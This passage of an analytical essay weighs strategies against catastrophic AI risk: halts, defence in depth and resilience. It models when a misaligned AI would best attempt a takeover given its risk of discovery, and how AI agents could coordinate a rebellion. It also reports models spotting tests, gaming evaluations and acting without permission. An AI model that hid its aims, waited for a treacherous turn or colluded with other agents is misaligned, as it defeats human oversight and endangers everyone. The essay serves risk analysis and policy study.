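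Narayanan and Kapoor claim that hardening systems against misuse also protects against misalignment. The AI Futures Project argues that if the defenders' AI is misaligned too, it could make a deal with the attacking AI. This objection weakens the claim, but it does not apply to standing defences that work without AI, such as an offline backup or a physical barrier between two networks. The danger is greatest for defences that depend on advanced AI, and these are the ones that would have to keep up with an AI attacker.

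The reply also rejects the idea that catastrophic misalignment is a "speculative" risk in a way that nuclear war is not. Forecasters disagree widely about nuclear war as well, and in both cases facts we don't yet know could settle the matter. It points out that in early 2020 some people thought the assumptions behind predictions of a global coronavirus pandemic were too unproven to act on. The reply accuses Narayanan and Kapoor of treating great uncertainty as if it were safety. This is partly unfair, since the Knight essay does recommend research and harmless precautions. But these may not be enough if, as the reply puts it, "we get exactly one chance to handle the biggest risk of all".

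### What waiting costs an AI

The argument so far leaves out the risk an AI takes by waiting. Its developers may discover its aims, change them in further training or replace it with a newer model, any of which could end its chance to act. It might therefore do better to act early despite poor odds, in which case people would probably see a failed attempt.

A simple model illustrates the trade-off. Suppose an attempt to take control after t years of waiting succeeds with probability 1 − e^(−at), where a larger a means that the AI's chances improve faster. Suppose also that the AI faces a constant yearly hazard h of discovery or replacement, so the chance that it is still in place after t years is e^(−ht). Its overall chance of taking control is then

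S(t) = e^(−ht) × (1 − e^(−at)).

Waiting makes the first factor smaller and the second larger. The product is greatest after (1/a) × ln((a + h)/h) years, when e^(−at) = h/(a + h). An attempt at that moment succeeds with probability a/(a + h). The table shows the results for a = 0.5, with percentages rounded. A hazard of 0.1 means about a 10 percent chance of discovery or replacement within a year, and a hazard of 1 means about 63 percent.

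| Hazard h | Best time to act | Chance that an attempt at that time succeeds | AI discovered or replaced first | AI tries and fails | AI takes control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.6 years | 83% | 30% | 12% | 58% |
| 0.5 | 1.4 years | 50% | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| 1 | 0.8 years | 33% | 56% | 30% | 15% |

When the hazard is low, the treacherous turn works much as Bostrom feared. The AI waits for years and usually wins when it acts. When the hazard is high, it has to act within about ten months, and two out of three attempts fail visibly. The objection is therefore serious, but developers can raise the hazard by inspecting and replacing their systems often, which makes waiting a poor strategy for the AI.

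However, early failures help only if people respond to them. Suppose that after every failure, developers built a similar system under the same conditions, with a hazard of 1. Over ten such systems, the chance that at least one took control would be about 80 percent.

The result depends only on the ratio of a to h, so it changes with the steepness of progress. If AI research by AI made a ten times larger, an AI facing a hazard of 1 would wait only about four months and succeed in 83 percent of its attempts, the same rate as before at a hazard of 0.1. Developers would have to discover or replace misaligned systems ten times as fast to keep the odds where they were.

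Some of what the model leaves out would help the AI. It treats the hazard as fixed, but an AI that learned to hide better would lower it. People may also be slow to notice, as they were with the wiki page that OpenAI's agents used for months. Being replaced might not count as a loss for the AI. Bostrom pointed out in *Superintelligence* that an AI might accept shutdown if it expected its developers to give the next system similar aims. A newly trained AI might also be strong from its first day, with no weak period in which to catch it.

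The model also leaves out factors that would help the developers. It assumes that the AI's chance of success eventually approaches certainty, but improving defences might keep it low forever. It assumes that the AI knows its own odds, but an overconfident system would act too soon. The AI in the model also cares only about taking control, while a system that could get much of what it aimed for by cooperating might never attempt a takeover.

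The known incidents don't show which case is closer to the truth. In a July 2026 interview for the 80,000 Hours podcast, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, says that the attack on Hugging Face combined kinds of behaviour that people had already seen separately. He expects future systems with longer-term goals to fail far more ambitiously. The attack shows that some present systems act without waiting for a decisive advantage, but it is little evidence of how systems that can plan over years would behave. Kokotajlo mainly worries that those systems would conceal their misalignment until they no longer needed to.

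### Proposals to halt or delay superintelligence

People who accept this argument want to delay the first critical try until somebody knows how to succeed. In his 2023 essay, Soares doubted that a pause for alignment research would be enough, and recommended that humanity "stop entirely" and look for another route to a good future, such as uploading human minds to computers. In their 2025 book, he and Yudkowsky called for governments to enforce a worldwide halt to the development of more powerful AI.

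*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) turns this demand into a draft treaty. A coalition led by the United States and China would limit how much computation anyone may use to train an AI, track AI chips to check compliance, and ban research that leads towards superintelligence. Existing AI applications would remain available. According to the paper, the United States would give up its technological lead, inspections might leak sensitive information, and industry and financial markets would suffer, but these drawbacks are worth accepting because a race to superintelligence would be more dangerous.

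In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario in which American and Chinese action postpones superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The announcement, *AI 2040*, describes the plan as a recommendation, not a prediction. Kokotajlo summarises it in four principles. Governments would forbid rapid automated AI research, make companies publish how they train their models, let several companies in several countries reach a similar level, and make the progress reversible if the deal collapsed.

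The writer Scott Alexander, who contributed some text to the scenario but speaks only for himself, explains how the plan would work in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*. The two countries would move nearly all AI chips to data centres that each side could inspect. The Project estimates that the countries could find 98.5 percent of existing chips, and that a secret programme using the remaining 1.5 percent would need more than a decade to become decisive. The countries would raise a shared limit on AI capability, then pause in the mid-2030s at the level of the best human experts. They would use those systems, under heavy guard, to work on alignment.

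Alexander also explains why the delay cannot last forever. Arms control treaties tend to break down, the hidden chips would eventually matter, and better technology would one day let people train dangerous AI on modest hardware. Kokotajlo adds that if the deal failed, the race would resume with perhaps ten or a hundred times as much computing power as before. This closely resembles Narayanan and Kapoor's picture of a dam that eventually breaks. To address this, Plan A proposes building new data centres where the rival could destroy them, such as American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada. Destroying them would return both countries roughly to where they started, if the rival was willing and able to act in time.

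The plan also addresses some of Narayanan and Kapoor's concerns about concentrated power, since it spreads AI among many companies and countries. It still requires extensive cooperation between rival governments, and Kokotajlo and his co-authors give it or something like it only a 5 to 20 percent chance of happening. Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to do the same. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project published tentative proposals for such domestic rules.

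A delay postpones the first critical try but doesn't remove it. In Alexander's account, people would give AI systems the final say over matters such as nuclear weapons around 2040, once they were very certain that the systems were aligned. Soares's doubts about whether officials can recognise a real solution would apply to that decision too. Plan A allows the pause to continue indefinitely if nobody has solved alignment by then. Kokotajlo would put the chance of a total catastrophe at roughly 15 percent even if governments adopted the plan.

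## The case for combining prevention, response and recovery

Kokotajlo's 15 percent means he would expect Plan A to end in catastrophe about one time in seven. Supporters of the third view think every defence has some chance of failing. They therefore want several defences in a row, so that a disaster has to get through all of them. Nobody can respond in time to a sudden harm, which removes one of these defences, so more of the effort has to go into the others.

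### Three chances multiplied together

In 2020 three researchers at Oxford, Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, put this idea into a formula. They divide the path to human extinction into three steps. A catastrophe starts, it grows to a global scale, and it either kills everyone or leaves survivors who never recover. The chance that a particular danger causes extinction, over a period such as the rest of this century, is then

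p = c × g × e.

Here c is the chance that the danger causes a catastrophe, g is the chance that such a catastrophe becomes global, and e is the chance that a global catastrophe ends in extinction. Prevention lowers c, response lowers g, and the ability to survive and rebuild lowers e. Cotton-Barratt and his co-authors call this ability resilience, but "recovery" is a clearer name. Their "response" is broader than adaptive response, because it includes measures people take in advance to limit the damage. Many standing defences therefore lower g as well.

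Let e be the chance that nobody can ever undo a global catastrophe. This definition covers an irreversible seizure of control, even if it kills nobody. The numbers in this table are invented.

| Harm | Starts (c) | Spreads (g) | Proves final (e) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growing harm | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1% |
| Single blow that nobody can interrupt | 0.1 | 1 | 0.5 | 5% |
| Seizure of control that nobody can undo | 0.1 | 1 | 1 | 10% |

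When the harm grows slowly, responders stop four out of five catastrophes before they become global. Nobody can interrupt the single blow, so it always becomes global (g = 1), but the survivors still recover half the time. The seizure of control also always becomes global, and the survivors never recover (e = 1). All three harms are equally likely to start, but the seizure is ten times as likely as the slow-growing harm to end in permanent disaster.

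Halving any factor halves the total. For the single blow, lowering c from 0.1 to 0.05 cuts the total from 5 percent to 2.5 percent, and so does lowering e from 0.5 to 0.25. Taking the same 0.05 off e would lower the total only to 4.5 percent. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore advise asking which factor one can halve the most times.

A factor close to 1 may be very hard to halve. Their example is a large asteroid. If it causes a catastrophe at all, that catastrophe will almost certainly be global, so g is close to 1 and hardly anything will lower it. They would rather spend money on finding and deflecting asteroids, which lowers c, and on securing food production, which lowers e.

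Suppose a government has $700 million to spend on reducing the risk from the single blow. Halving either c or e costs $100 million the first time, $200 million the second and $400 million the third. If the government spends everything on prevention, it halves c three times and the risk falls from 5 percent to about 0.6 percent. If it halves c twice and e twice, the risk falls to about 0.3 percent and it still has $100 million left. With only $100 million, it could halve just one factor, so it would have no reason to divide the money. Defence in depth therefore makes most sense for governments with large budgets, because they can use up the cheap measures in one layer and move on to the next.

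For the seizure of control, only prevention can reduce the risk, and spending the $700 million on prevention lowers it from 10 percent to 1.25 percent. Here the layered approach leads to the same policy that Yudkowsky and Soares recommend, and the disagreement is about whether g and e are really 1. Cotton-Barratt and his co-authors discuss an AI agent that improves itself rapidly and kills humans to stop them interfering. They think it would probably grow through "leverage", in a few very large steps. This leaves few opportunities to respond, but blocking even one step would help a lot. Recovery looks harder, because an opponent trying to kill everyone can anticipate survivors' plans.

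The value of 1 for g in the single blow also depends on what people have built beforehand. If separate power grids kept half of such attacks from becoming global, g would be 0.5 and the total would be 2.5 percent, the same as if half of the attacks had been prevented.

### Where separate factors mislead

The formula is correct by definition, because g and e are the chances of a later step given the earlier ones. People make mistakes when they estimate each factor on its own, or assume that a measure changes only one of them. Cotton-Barratt and his co-authors leave such interactions out of their model, but they give the example of traffic restrictions during a pandemic, which might slow research on a treatment. A measure meant to lower g could therefore raise e.

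Restriction could also make shocks larger, as Narayanan and Kapoor fear. If a restriction halves c, the chance of the growing harm, from 0.1 to 0.05 but raises g from 0.2 to 0.5, the total rises from 1 percent to 1.25 percent. Halving c lowers the total only if g × e less than doubles.

An intelligent opponent also makes the factors depend on each other. A good response may deter an attacker who expects it to work, which lowers c. But if an AI system waited patiently for its treacherous turn, estimates of g based on the clumsy failures of earlier systems would be too low.

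One disaster can also weaken the defences against another. In the deadliest accident in aviation history, two planes collided on a runway. According to Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, a terrorist attack at a different airport had diverted planes to the one where the collision happened, which became so congested that taxiing planes had to share the runway with those taking off. Somebody who studied terrorism and runway safety separately would have missed this connection.

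AI could make such connections worse. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that the same institutions and infrastructure may support both control over AI and recovery after a catastrophe. An attack that disabled them would raise g and e together. The paper also lists the gradual handover of authority to AI systems as a way to lose control permanently. That process has no obvious start, so c has no clear meaning until somebody decides which handover counts as the catastrophe.

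### Wildavsky's rule

Using the formula to divide money also requires someone to estimate its factors. The American political scientist Aaron Wildavsky proposed a rule for dangers that people know too little about to make such estimates. Boin, Comfort and Demchak (2010) name him in *The Rise of Resilience* as one of the first to establish resilience in the social sciences, as a counterweight to an obsession with preventing risks, but add that his work never inspired much empirical research.

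In *Trial Without Error*, a letter he wrote after the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island, Wildavsky (1979) argued that a society needs a balance of anticipation and resilience. Anticipation means trying to stop a harm before it occurs, and resilience means overcoming difficulties afterwards. Relying on resilience for everything would overload the capacity to respond. But possible harms are endless, and guarding against all of them would use up the resources that a response needs. So he wanted to guard against only the most likely or most dangerous ones and deal with the rest as they occurred.

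In *Searching for Safety* (1988), Wildavsky accepts that society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm, but he thinks that learning from error is usually better. He argues that people should anticipate a danger when they can predict it well and know what to do about it, and otherwise rely mainly on resilience. For example, a town whose river floods to about the same height every spring can build a levee. When nobody can predict what the next new disease will be, a hospital does better to keep spare beds and staff who can switch tasks quickly. Longstaff (2018), in *Implementation and Measurement of Strategies for the Unpredictable*, likewise considers resilience most useful against risks that nobody can prevent or predict.

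The rule has a problem when a danger is both poorly understood and irreversible. It calls for resilience against poorly understood dangers, but resilience means recovering, and nobody recovers from an irreversible harm. The rule depends on errors leaving somebody able to learn from them. In *The Prophylactic Presidency*, Wildavsky and Weiner (1978) had already considered conditions so precarious that the slightest error could spread through the whole system and cause a catastrophe. They wrote that people in such conditions need to anticipate the difficulties from which they could not recover. Wildavsky agrees with Bostrom on this point.

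This exception could easily come to cover most cases, since opponents of any new technology can claim that it might do irreversible harm. In his 1979 letter, Wildavsky wrote that the steam engine would never have survived a demand for guarantees against error. Proving that no harm will occur is extremely expensive, because it means ruling out one hypothetical danger after another. He also objected to adding extra caution at the end of a risk assessment, because the assessment already accounts for how terrible each outcome would be and the extra caution would count that twice.

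One way to limit the exception is to require evidence that recovery would fail. People can often collect some of this evidence before the danger exists. In *Risk and resilience for unknown, unquantifiable, systemic, and unlikely/catastrophic threats*, Baum (2015) finds that threats are rarely completely unknown, and that the limited information people usually have is enough to use both risk analysis and resilience.

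### Mirror life

In December 2024, the biologist Kate Adamala and 37 colleagues warned in *Science* that mirror life could pose this kind of danger. Many molecules in living things are left- or right-handed, like gloves. All known organisms build their proteins from left-handed amino acids and their DNA from right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would have all of this reversed. Adamala had worked towards building such a cell, but nobody can make one yet, and the scientists thought it would take at least another decade.

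Immune systems identify bacteria largely by the shapes of their molecules, so they might fail to detect a mirror bacterium. The viruses and other predators that limit ordinary bacteria might not be able to attack it either. It might live on nutrients that have no handedness, spread through soil and water, and infect people, animals and plants.

A mirror bacterium would do its damage gradually, perhaps spreading for months or years while everyone watched, and the response could still fail because no remedy worked on a large enough scale. Drugs might protect some patients, but nobody knows how to remove a bacterium from the world's soils and oceans. Adamala and her colleagues also did not trust engineered safety features, which people could remove or get wrong. They therefore thought that g and e might both be high, while c was still almost entirely under human control. They recommended that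 nobody create mirror bacteria unless compelling new evidence showed them to be safe, and that funders not support attempts to create them.

Much of this remains uncertain, since nobody has observed a mirror organism. That uncertainty would be a reason to experiment and learn under Wildavsky's ordinary rule. But the scientists had specific reasons to think recovery would fail, beyond a general worry that something might go terribly wrong. The burden of prevention was also small. Building a mirror cell would take a long, deliberate and expensive programme, and a ban would still let chemists make individual mirror molecules, which cannot reproduce and may be useful as drugs.

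The boundary is less clear in practice. Scientists who met in Paris and Manchester in 2025 discussed how far research should go. For example, a mirror-image version of the ribosome, the part of a cell that assembles proteins, could help make long-lasting drugs but would also be a large step towards a mirror cell.

The choice is much harder for advanced AI because companies are already building it and earning money from it, and the research that makes it useful may also be what makes it dangerous. The argument for not building mirror bacteria supports stopping before an irreversible step, but it gives no way to identify that step in AI development.

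### Resilience in the international reports of 2026

Two international reports in 2026 included resilience as one layer of protection against AI harms. The *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio and colleagues, covers it as part of risk management, after companies' own practices, technical safeguards and open-weight models. These earlier layers need a backup because testing could miss a dangerous capability before release. Bengio and colleagues found that it has become more common for models to distinguish a test from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations.

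They use the term "evidence dilemma" for the choice between acting on poor evidence and acting too late, and add that early action may entrench measures that don't work. The dilemma also applies to resilience, since there is still little evidence that resilience works against harms from AI.

Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) add societal resilience to the Singapore Consensus, a research agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. The 2025 edition covered assessing risks, developing safe systems and controlling systems after release. They added resilience because growing numbers of misuse and malfunction incidents show that preventing harm is not enough on its own. They consider it especially important for open-weight models, whose safeguards users can remove fairly easily and which they estimate to be 3 to 12 months behind the best closed models.

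The incidents are good evidence that prevention sometimes fails, but much weaker evidence that resilience would work against a sudden catastrophe, because the misuse that has grown most consists of cyberattacks and sexual abuse material, which people can observe and respond to case by case. The Consensus also notes that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents. Some of the failures therefore show a need to use prevention better, as well as to add measures for when it fails.

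Most of what the Consensus proposes under resilience is still a subject for research. Its priorities include patching software flaws faster, reporting serious incidents and screening orders for synthetic DNA. All of these could be useful, but nobody yet knows whether they would halve the damage from an attack or reduce it by 2 percent. Longstaff has always resisted the idea that anyone can measure resilience in any system. If she is right, a government cannot easily follow the advice to spend where halving is cheapest, because it doesn't know what halving g or e would cost.

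The evidence about recovery from other catastrophes is somewhat better. *Extinction of the human species*, a 2025 review, finds it unclear how plausibly nuclear war, pandemics or environmental degradation could cause extinction, which suggests that e might be small for all three. But survival can depend heavily on where people live and the type of catastrophe. *No Place to Hide?* compares regions across seven types, including nuclear war, pandemics and large cyberattacks, and finds none that is resilient to all of them. Australia does best across the widest range, but it still needs international trade and cooperation. An AI system that had seized control might deny survivors both, so we can infer little from these studies about e for a seizure.

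### Shared weaknesses and the price of prevention

People who fear a decisive AI failure can object that the layers are less separate than they look. If the same AI model tests new systems, watches for attacks and helps repair the damage, one hidden flaw could defeat all three layers. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues give a simpler example when they warn against storing the plans for a power cut on a computer. Unlike an asteroid, a capable opponent would look for such shared weaknesses.

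This objection, like the AI Futures Project's point about misaligned defenders, is weaker against layers that work without AI, such as paper plans and people who can run a power station by hand. It is harder to answer if the AI system is already powerful enough to overcome every human defence, because the number of layers then makes no difference.

Supporters of resilience counter that prevention can weaken the other defences. Wildavsky argues that expensive precautions favour large organisations because small ones cannot afford them. That leaves fewer, larger organisations facing the same risks in the same way, so an unexpected disaster does more damage. *Risks in the Modern World*, an account of his work by the free-market Competitive Enterprise Institute, reports that he wanted any regulation, at a minimum, to save more people than it kills. A regulation can kill people by making them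 poorer, since people with more money can buy healthier food, live in safer neighbourhoods and see doctors more often.

Suppose a country faces one known danger with a 5 percent chance of permanent disaster, and ten unforeseen ones with a 0.5 percent chance each. The total is about 10 percent. A preventive programme halves the risk from the known danger, which lowers the total by 2.5 points. But the country pays for it by cutting emergency services and research, and the chance of disaster from each unforeseen danger rises to 0.75 percent. That adds 2.5 points, so the country is no safer.

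The result depends on how much the programme takes away from everything else. A ban on mirror bacteria would take away very little, but a worldwide halt to more powerful AI would take away far more, including any help that better AI could give against the unforeseen dangers. The halt would therefore need to reduce the known danger by more to be worthwhile. If the known danger were 20 percent instead of 5, halving it would remove 10 percentage points, enough to justify the same cuts to emergency services and research.

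## Whether one event could decide the outcome

A worldwide halt to developing more powerful AI is easiest to justify if one event could end every chance to respond. If no event could do that, the survivors of even the worst sudden harm can repair the damage and change their rules. People disagree about how AI could gain enough power to cause such an event, and about whether any attacker could overcome eight billion people spread around the world.

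### When a first try is dangerous

In a 2024 essay, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that Yudkowsky's point about AI alignment, that people must get it right on the first critical try, is true of every irreversible failure. If you drink from a new bottle of water, you assume that nobody has poisoned it, and if you are wrong you won't get to learn from the mistake. Hardly anybody worries about this, because poison is so unlikely. Similarly, a small experiment near a supervolcano could in theory set off an eruption that killed everyone, but that is no reason to cancel it if all the evidence indicates it won't.

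Avoiding a failure forever requires avoiding it on every try, not only the first. Suppose companies release 50 AI systems that could each take over, and each has an independent 1 percent chance of doing so. The chance of at least one takeover is then about 39 percent. If each system's chance is one in a million, the chance of at least one takeover falls to about 0.005 percent. The likelihood of failure on each try therefore matters much more than whether the try is the first.

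People sometimes get difficult things right the first time, such as the moon landing, by practising in safer conditions that are similar enough to the real ones. AI developers can also learn from failures that fall short of catastrophe, for example by catching an AI system in an attempt to take over. Carlsmith thinks the real worry is that these lower-stakes cases may not teach enough, which is a separate claim that the first-try argument doesn't prove. The main reason to believe it is the possibility of a treacherous turn, in which an AI behaves well only until it is strong enough to stop behaving well.

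Carlsmith also points out that "getting it right" may not require any skill. If ordinary training never produces "scheming", where an AI pretends to be aligned in order to gain power later, developers could be safe without having solved anything. If they didn't know this, though, they would be taking a frightening gamble.

A 10 percent risk of scheming can mean two different things. If one system in ten schemes, a company that releases 50 systems will almost certainly release at least one schemer. If there is a 10 percent chance that this kind of training always produces schemers, and otherwise it never does, the chance that the company has released a schemer is still 10 percent after 50 releases. Research on early systems is especially valuable in the second case, because developers could learn whether all the systems scheme by finding out whether one does.

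### The objection that the first try is really the last

Critics reply that the name "first try" is misleading. Today's AI systems are already fairly general but far too weak to disempower humanity. Since capabilities have grown in steps, developers will probably get to align many general systems before any of them becomes more powerful than everyone else combined. Earlier AI systems would also have done much of the work of designing that system, so it is unclear how far the attempt would be humanity's own.

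Another version of the first-try argument is that nobody could undo the decision to use AI widely. The critics accept that this may be true but point out that nobody can undo the adoption of electricity or the internet either. Irreversibility is therefore of little help in choosing an AI policy.

The critics are right that people will have many earlier tries, but these help only if they reveal something about the last one. Carlsmith notes that the ability to take over is a matter of degree, so each successive system may be more likely to succeed than the one before. Suppose five successive systems would succeed with probabilities of 1, 5, 20, 50 and 90 percent. If all five are misaligned and each makes an attempt as soon as it can, there is a 99 percent chance that people will see a failed attempt before a successful one. If none of them acts on odds below 80 percent, the first attempt comes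 from the fifth system and has a 90 percent chance of success. People would have had four earlier tries without seeing an attempt, and they might not know that the fifth was critical.

### Four kinds of decisive strategic advantage

Carlsmith places the first critical try at the point where AI first gains a decisive strategic advantage, meaning it would succeed in taking over if it tried. People are safe before that point because AI cannot take over, but afterwards their safety depends on AI choosing not to. He distinguishes four kinds of advantage.

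| Kind of advantage | Who could take over | What would have to happen |
|---|---|---|
| Unilateral | One AI agent, without help from other AI agents | The agent tries |
| Coordination | A set of AI agents that are able to work together | They agree to try and act together |
| Short-term correlation | A set of AI agents acting separately | They all seek power within a short period |
| Long-term correlation | A set of AI agents acting separately | They all seek power within a long period |

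Carlsmith counts copies of an AI as a single agent if, roughly, they share an origin and work towards the same results in the world. A thousand copies of one model could therefore hold a unilateral advantage.

The detection-versus-escalation test barely applies to a unilateral advantage, because an agent with a decisive advantage is by definition one that people cannot stop in time. A faster response can help only by preventing an agent from gaining that advantage.

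Carlsmith thinks that people could plausibly prevent any single AI from ever gaining this kind of advantage, and that they should try. They would need to keep the rest of the world, including other AI systems, powerful enough to defeat any one agent. This would be much harder if an agent could quickly copy or improve itself, or if it started far ahead of its rivals.

But using AI systems to restrain each other makes a coordination advantage more likely. Defending a network against a superhuman AI hacker may require a superhuman AI defender, and an army that faces AI weapons may want its own. Suppose people hold 40 percent of the world's power, ten AI agents hold 6 percent each, and the stronger side always wins. One agent rebelling alone would lose with 6 percent against 94, but nine rebelling together would win with 54 percent against 46.

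If a rebellion succeeds only when at least nine of ten AI agents join, the risk depends on whether the agents fail independently. If each has a separate 10 percent chance of joining, the chance of a successful rebellion is about one in 110 million. If they all learned from similar data and there is a 10 percent chance that this gave them the same hidden flaw, the chance is about 10 percent. The second case is a common-cause failure, in which several safeguards fail for one shared reason.

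Human societies have a similar weakness. No individual could conquer the world, but a large enough group within a country could often seize that country if its members all cooperated, as coups sometimes show. Carlsmith suggests asking how much of our safety from such groups comes from their members' good intentions and how much from other obstacles, such as the difficulty of organising in secret. Those obstacles may not hold back AI agents.

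People could reduce the danger by relying less on AI agents for defence and more on narrower software that doesn't pursue aims of its own, or on technology whose workings they can check. They could also cut off the channels agents might use to conspire, although AI agents already coordinated without permission in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. Carlsmith thinks some set of agents will probably gain a coordination advantage eventually if AI development continues unabated. The test barely applies here either, because a response that began only with the takeover would come too late. Messages between the agents might reveal a plot in advance, however.

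Agents that cannot communicate could still act at about the same time for separate reasons. A war or a natural disaster could improve the odds for all of them at once. An open attempt by one agent could also prompt others to act, either to share in its success or because they expected people to tighten controls if it failed. Carlsmith thinks it very unlikely that agents would all act at exactly the same moment without coordinating, but the risk that they would all act within a given period increases with its length.

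A longer period also gives people time to respond, so the test is useful again. Suppose ten AI agents escape human control over about a year, one every five weeks. Suppose also that people would permanently lose control if five were at large at once. If people take four weeks to detect and contain each agent, no more than one is ever at large. They could take up to 20 weeks and still have at most four at large, but at 21 weeks they would lose control, because the fifth agent would escape before they had contained the first.

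If a crisis caused all ten agents to escape in the same week, even the four-week response would fail. Carlsmith therefore expects a long-term correlation advantage to be easier to avoid than a short-term one. People can work on both problems by containing agents faster and making society able to withstand more of them at once.

One reader of Carlsmith's essay objects that people could lose meaningful control without any AI gaining a decisive advantage. Competition might reward the organisations that leave the most decisions to AI, and this reliance could later give an AI the power to take over. Looking for the first dangerous agent would then miss the beginning of the problem, when society's dependence on AI crossed a threshold.

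### RAND's study of human extinction

The most extreme event would kill everyone. According to *Extinction of the human species*, a catastrophe would have to eliminate virtually all humans across the many environments they live in, and leave any survivors unable to support themselves or reproduce. People would also have to be unable to learn about the threat and respond adequately.

In 2025, researchers at RAND studied whether AI could cause human extinction. Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist who led the project with an engineer and a mathematician, describes their method in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* They tried to disprove the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. They considered nuclear war, pathogens and changes to the climate. They did not count the collapse of civilisation as extinction, and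 they examined only whether an AI could succeed, without estimating how likely it was to try.

Nuclear war was judged the least likely route to extinction. Even if an AI could launch all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads, some people would probably survive the explosions, fallout and nuclear winter. Everyone would notice such an attack, and much of its destruction might be over within hours, so it would be a single event. Survivors would then face years of hunger and cold, and the food and equipment they had stored would matter a great deal.

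The researchers found pathogens harder to dismiss. A disease that killed 99.99 percent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks the species could eventually recover from a few thousand survivors. Some communities would isolate themselves as soon as they heard of the disease, so to cause extinction an AI would have to find and kill them afterwards. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the researchers' conclusion that they could neither determine whether a pathogen was likely to cause extinction nor rule it out. A global pandemic would be highly visible and would take at least weeks to spread, which would be too little time to save most people but might be enough for a remote island to close its harbour.

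The climate scenario came closest to disproving the hypothesis. According to the study, ordinary global warming would not kill everyone, but much stronger greenhouse gases could make the whole planet uninhabitable. The study calls this a true extinction threat but leaves AI's role in it uncertain. The AI would have to produce the gases on an enormous industrial scale and hide this from international monitors, who would probably have plenty of time to detect it. But these gases can stay in the atmosphere for hundreds or thousands of years, so a response that began only when people felt the warming might be too late.

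In all three cases, the researchers concluded that extinction would require an AI with four things:

- the objective of causing it;
- control over the relevant physical systems, such as weapons or factories;
- the ability to persuade people to help and to hide what it was doing;
- the ability to keep running without people to maintain it.

They thought an attempt would fail if any of these four were missing, and that none of their scenarios could happen by accident. They also thought somebody might plausibly build an AI with all four, perhaps unintentionally. In his Scientific American account, Vermeer opposes stopping AI development because people would lose its benefits to avoid a highly uncertain catastrophe. He prefers measures that reduce the risk whoever the attacker is, such as cutting the number of nuclear weapons, restricting the most potent greenhouse gases and watching for pandemics.

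### Whether the findings hold for a more capable attacker

In *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, the Existential Risk Observatory, which studies extinction risks, rejected RAND's conclusion. It argues that RAND's researchers tried to predict the plans of something much smarter than themselves and gave no reason why an advanced AI would limit itself to three methods they already knew about.

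This objection is weaker against the findings about nuclear weapons, because the number of warheads is the same however clever the attacker is. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) divides experts' fears into people using AI as a weapon and people losing control of it, and the limits of a nuclear arsenal apply equally to both. But persuading people, hiding a factory and finding isolated communities all depend on skill, so estimates of how hard these would be for a human attacker may be far too high for a superhuman one.

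The possibility of unknown methods is also hard to weigh. No study could exclude them all, so appealing to them cannot show that extinction is likely. Readers who commented on the Observatory's article made a similar complaint and asked for a concrete example. One argued that even a rogue AI would have only a limited set of tools for killing everyone. That seems reasonable, but RAND's researchers examined three methods mostly one at a time and acknowledged that an attacker might combine several.

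The Observatory's better argument is that an AI could take control without killing most people. In May 1940, German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, and the Netherlands, a country of nine million, surrendered. The Observatory puts the deaths at roughly 0.01 percent of the population. That figure makes the conquest look easier than it was, because it leaves out the days of fighting before the bombing and the German army already in the country. But the example shows that a population can stop resisting while nearly everyone is alive. RAND's finding that some people would survive therefore doesn't establish that anyone could respond.

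An AI in control would also have no need to hurry. The Observatory argues that it could cause extinction later, by any method and over any length of time. One commenter thought this unfairly changed the question, because RAND had deliberately limited its study to extinction and control would not make nuclear weapons any deadlier. The commenter is right about the weapons, but control would remove much of what made RAND's other routes to extinction difficult, because a government that answered to an AI would not inspect the AI's factories.

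Sienicki and Sienicki clarify the disagreement by treating extinction, irreversible collapse and permanent disempowerment as separate outcomes. Evidence that an AI could cause great disruption doesn't show that it could cause any of these, and each needs its own explanation of why people could not intervene or recover. RAND's study gives good reasons to doubt that extinction could be quick, but it contains little about disempowerment.

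The last of RAND's four requirements may protect people from extinction for some time. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of opposing arguments about AI risk, includes one speaker's claim that AI will become superintelligent before it can survive without human infrastructure. If civilisation collapsed, the AI would stop working and some humans would survive. An AI that needed to keep running would therefore have a reason to keep power stations and their workers safe. This makes sudden extinction less likely, but it would not prevent a takeover that kept the workers alive and forced them to obey.

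People who expect a sudden takeover have rarely worked out its steps as carefully as RAND did for extinction. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) finds that they tend to focus on preventing or aligning superintelligence and pay less attention to concrete scenarios. The paper's own model is also short, going from a superintelligent AI to a single catastrophic plan and then to extinction. Its safeguards are mainly at the beginning, where developers would halt work as models approached dangerous levels of automated research. That would make sense if nobody could interrupt the plan later, but the model has too few steps to show whether anyone could.

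### Measuring the balance of power

The dispute would be much easier to settle if people could measure an AI system's power against everything that would oppose it. Sienicki and Sienicki express the comparison as a gap,

G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t),

where C_AI is what AI systems can do at time t that has serious consequences, and C_control is society's capacity to understand, restrict and interrupt them. A growing gap would be a warning but would not prove that control had failed, since people might have started with a large margin. A constant gap could already be unsafe.

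There is no agreed way to measure either quantity, and a single number might mislead. For example, an AI could be better than any human at breaking into computers and still depend on a few hundred technicians for its electricity. The two quantities also overlap when AI systems do the defending. In the example with ten agents, each agent that joins the rebellion adds 6 points to one side and takes 6 from the other, so the gap changes by 12 points.

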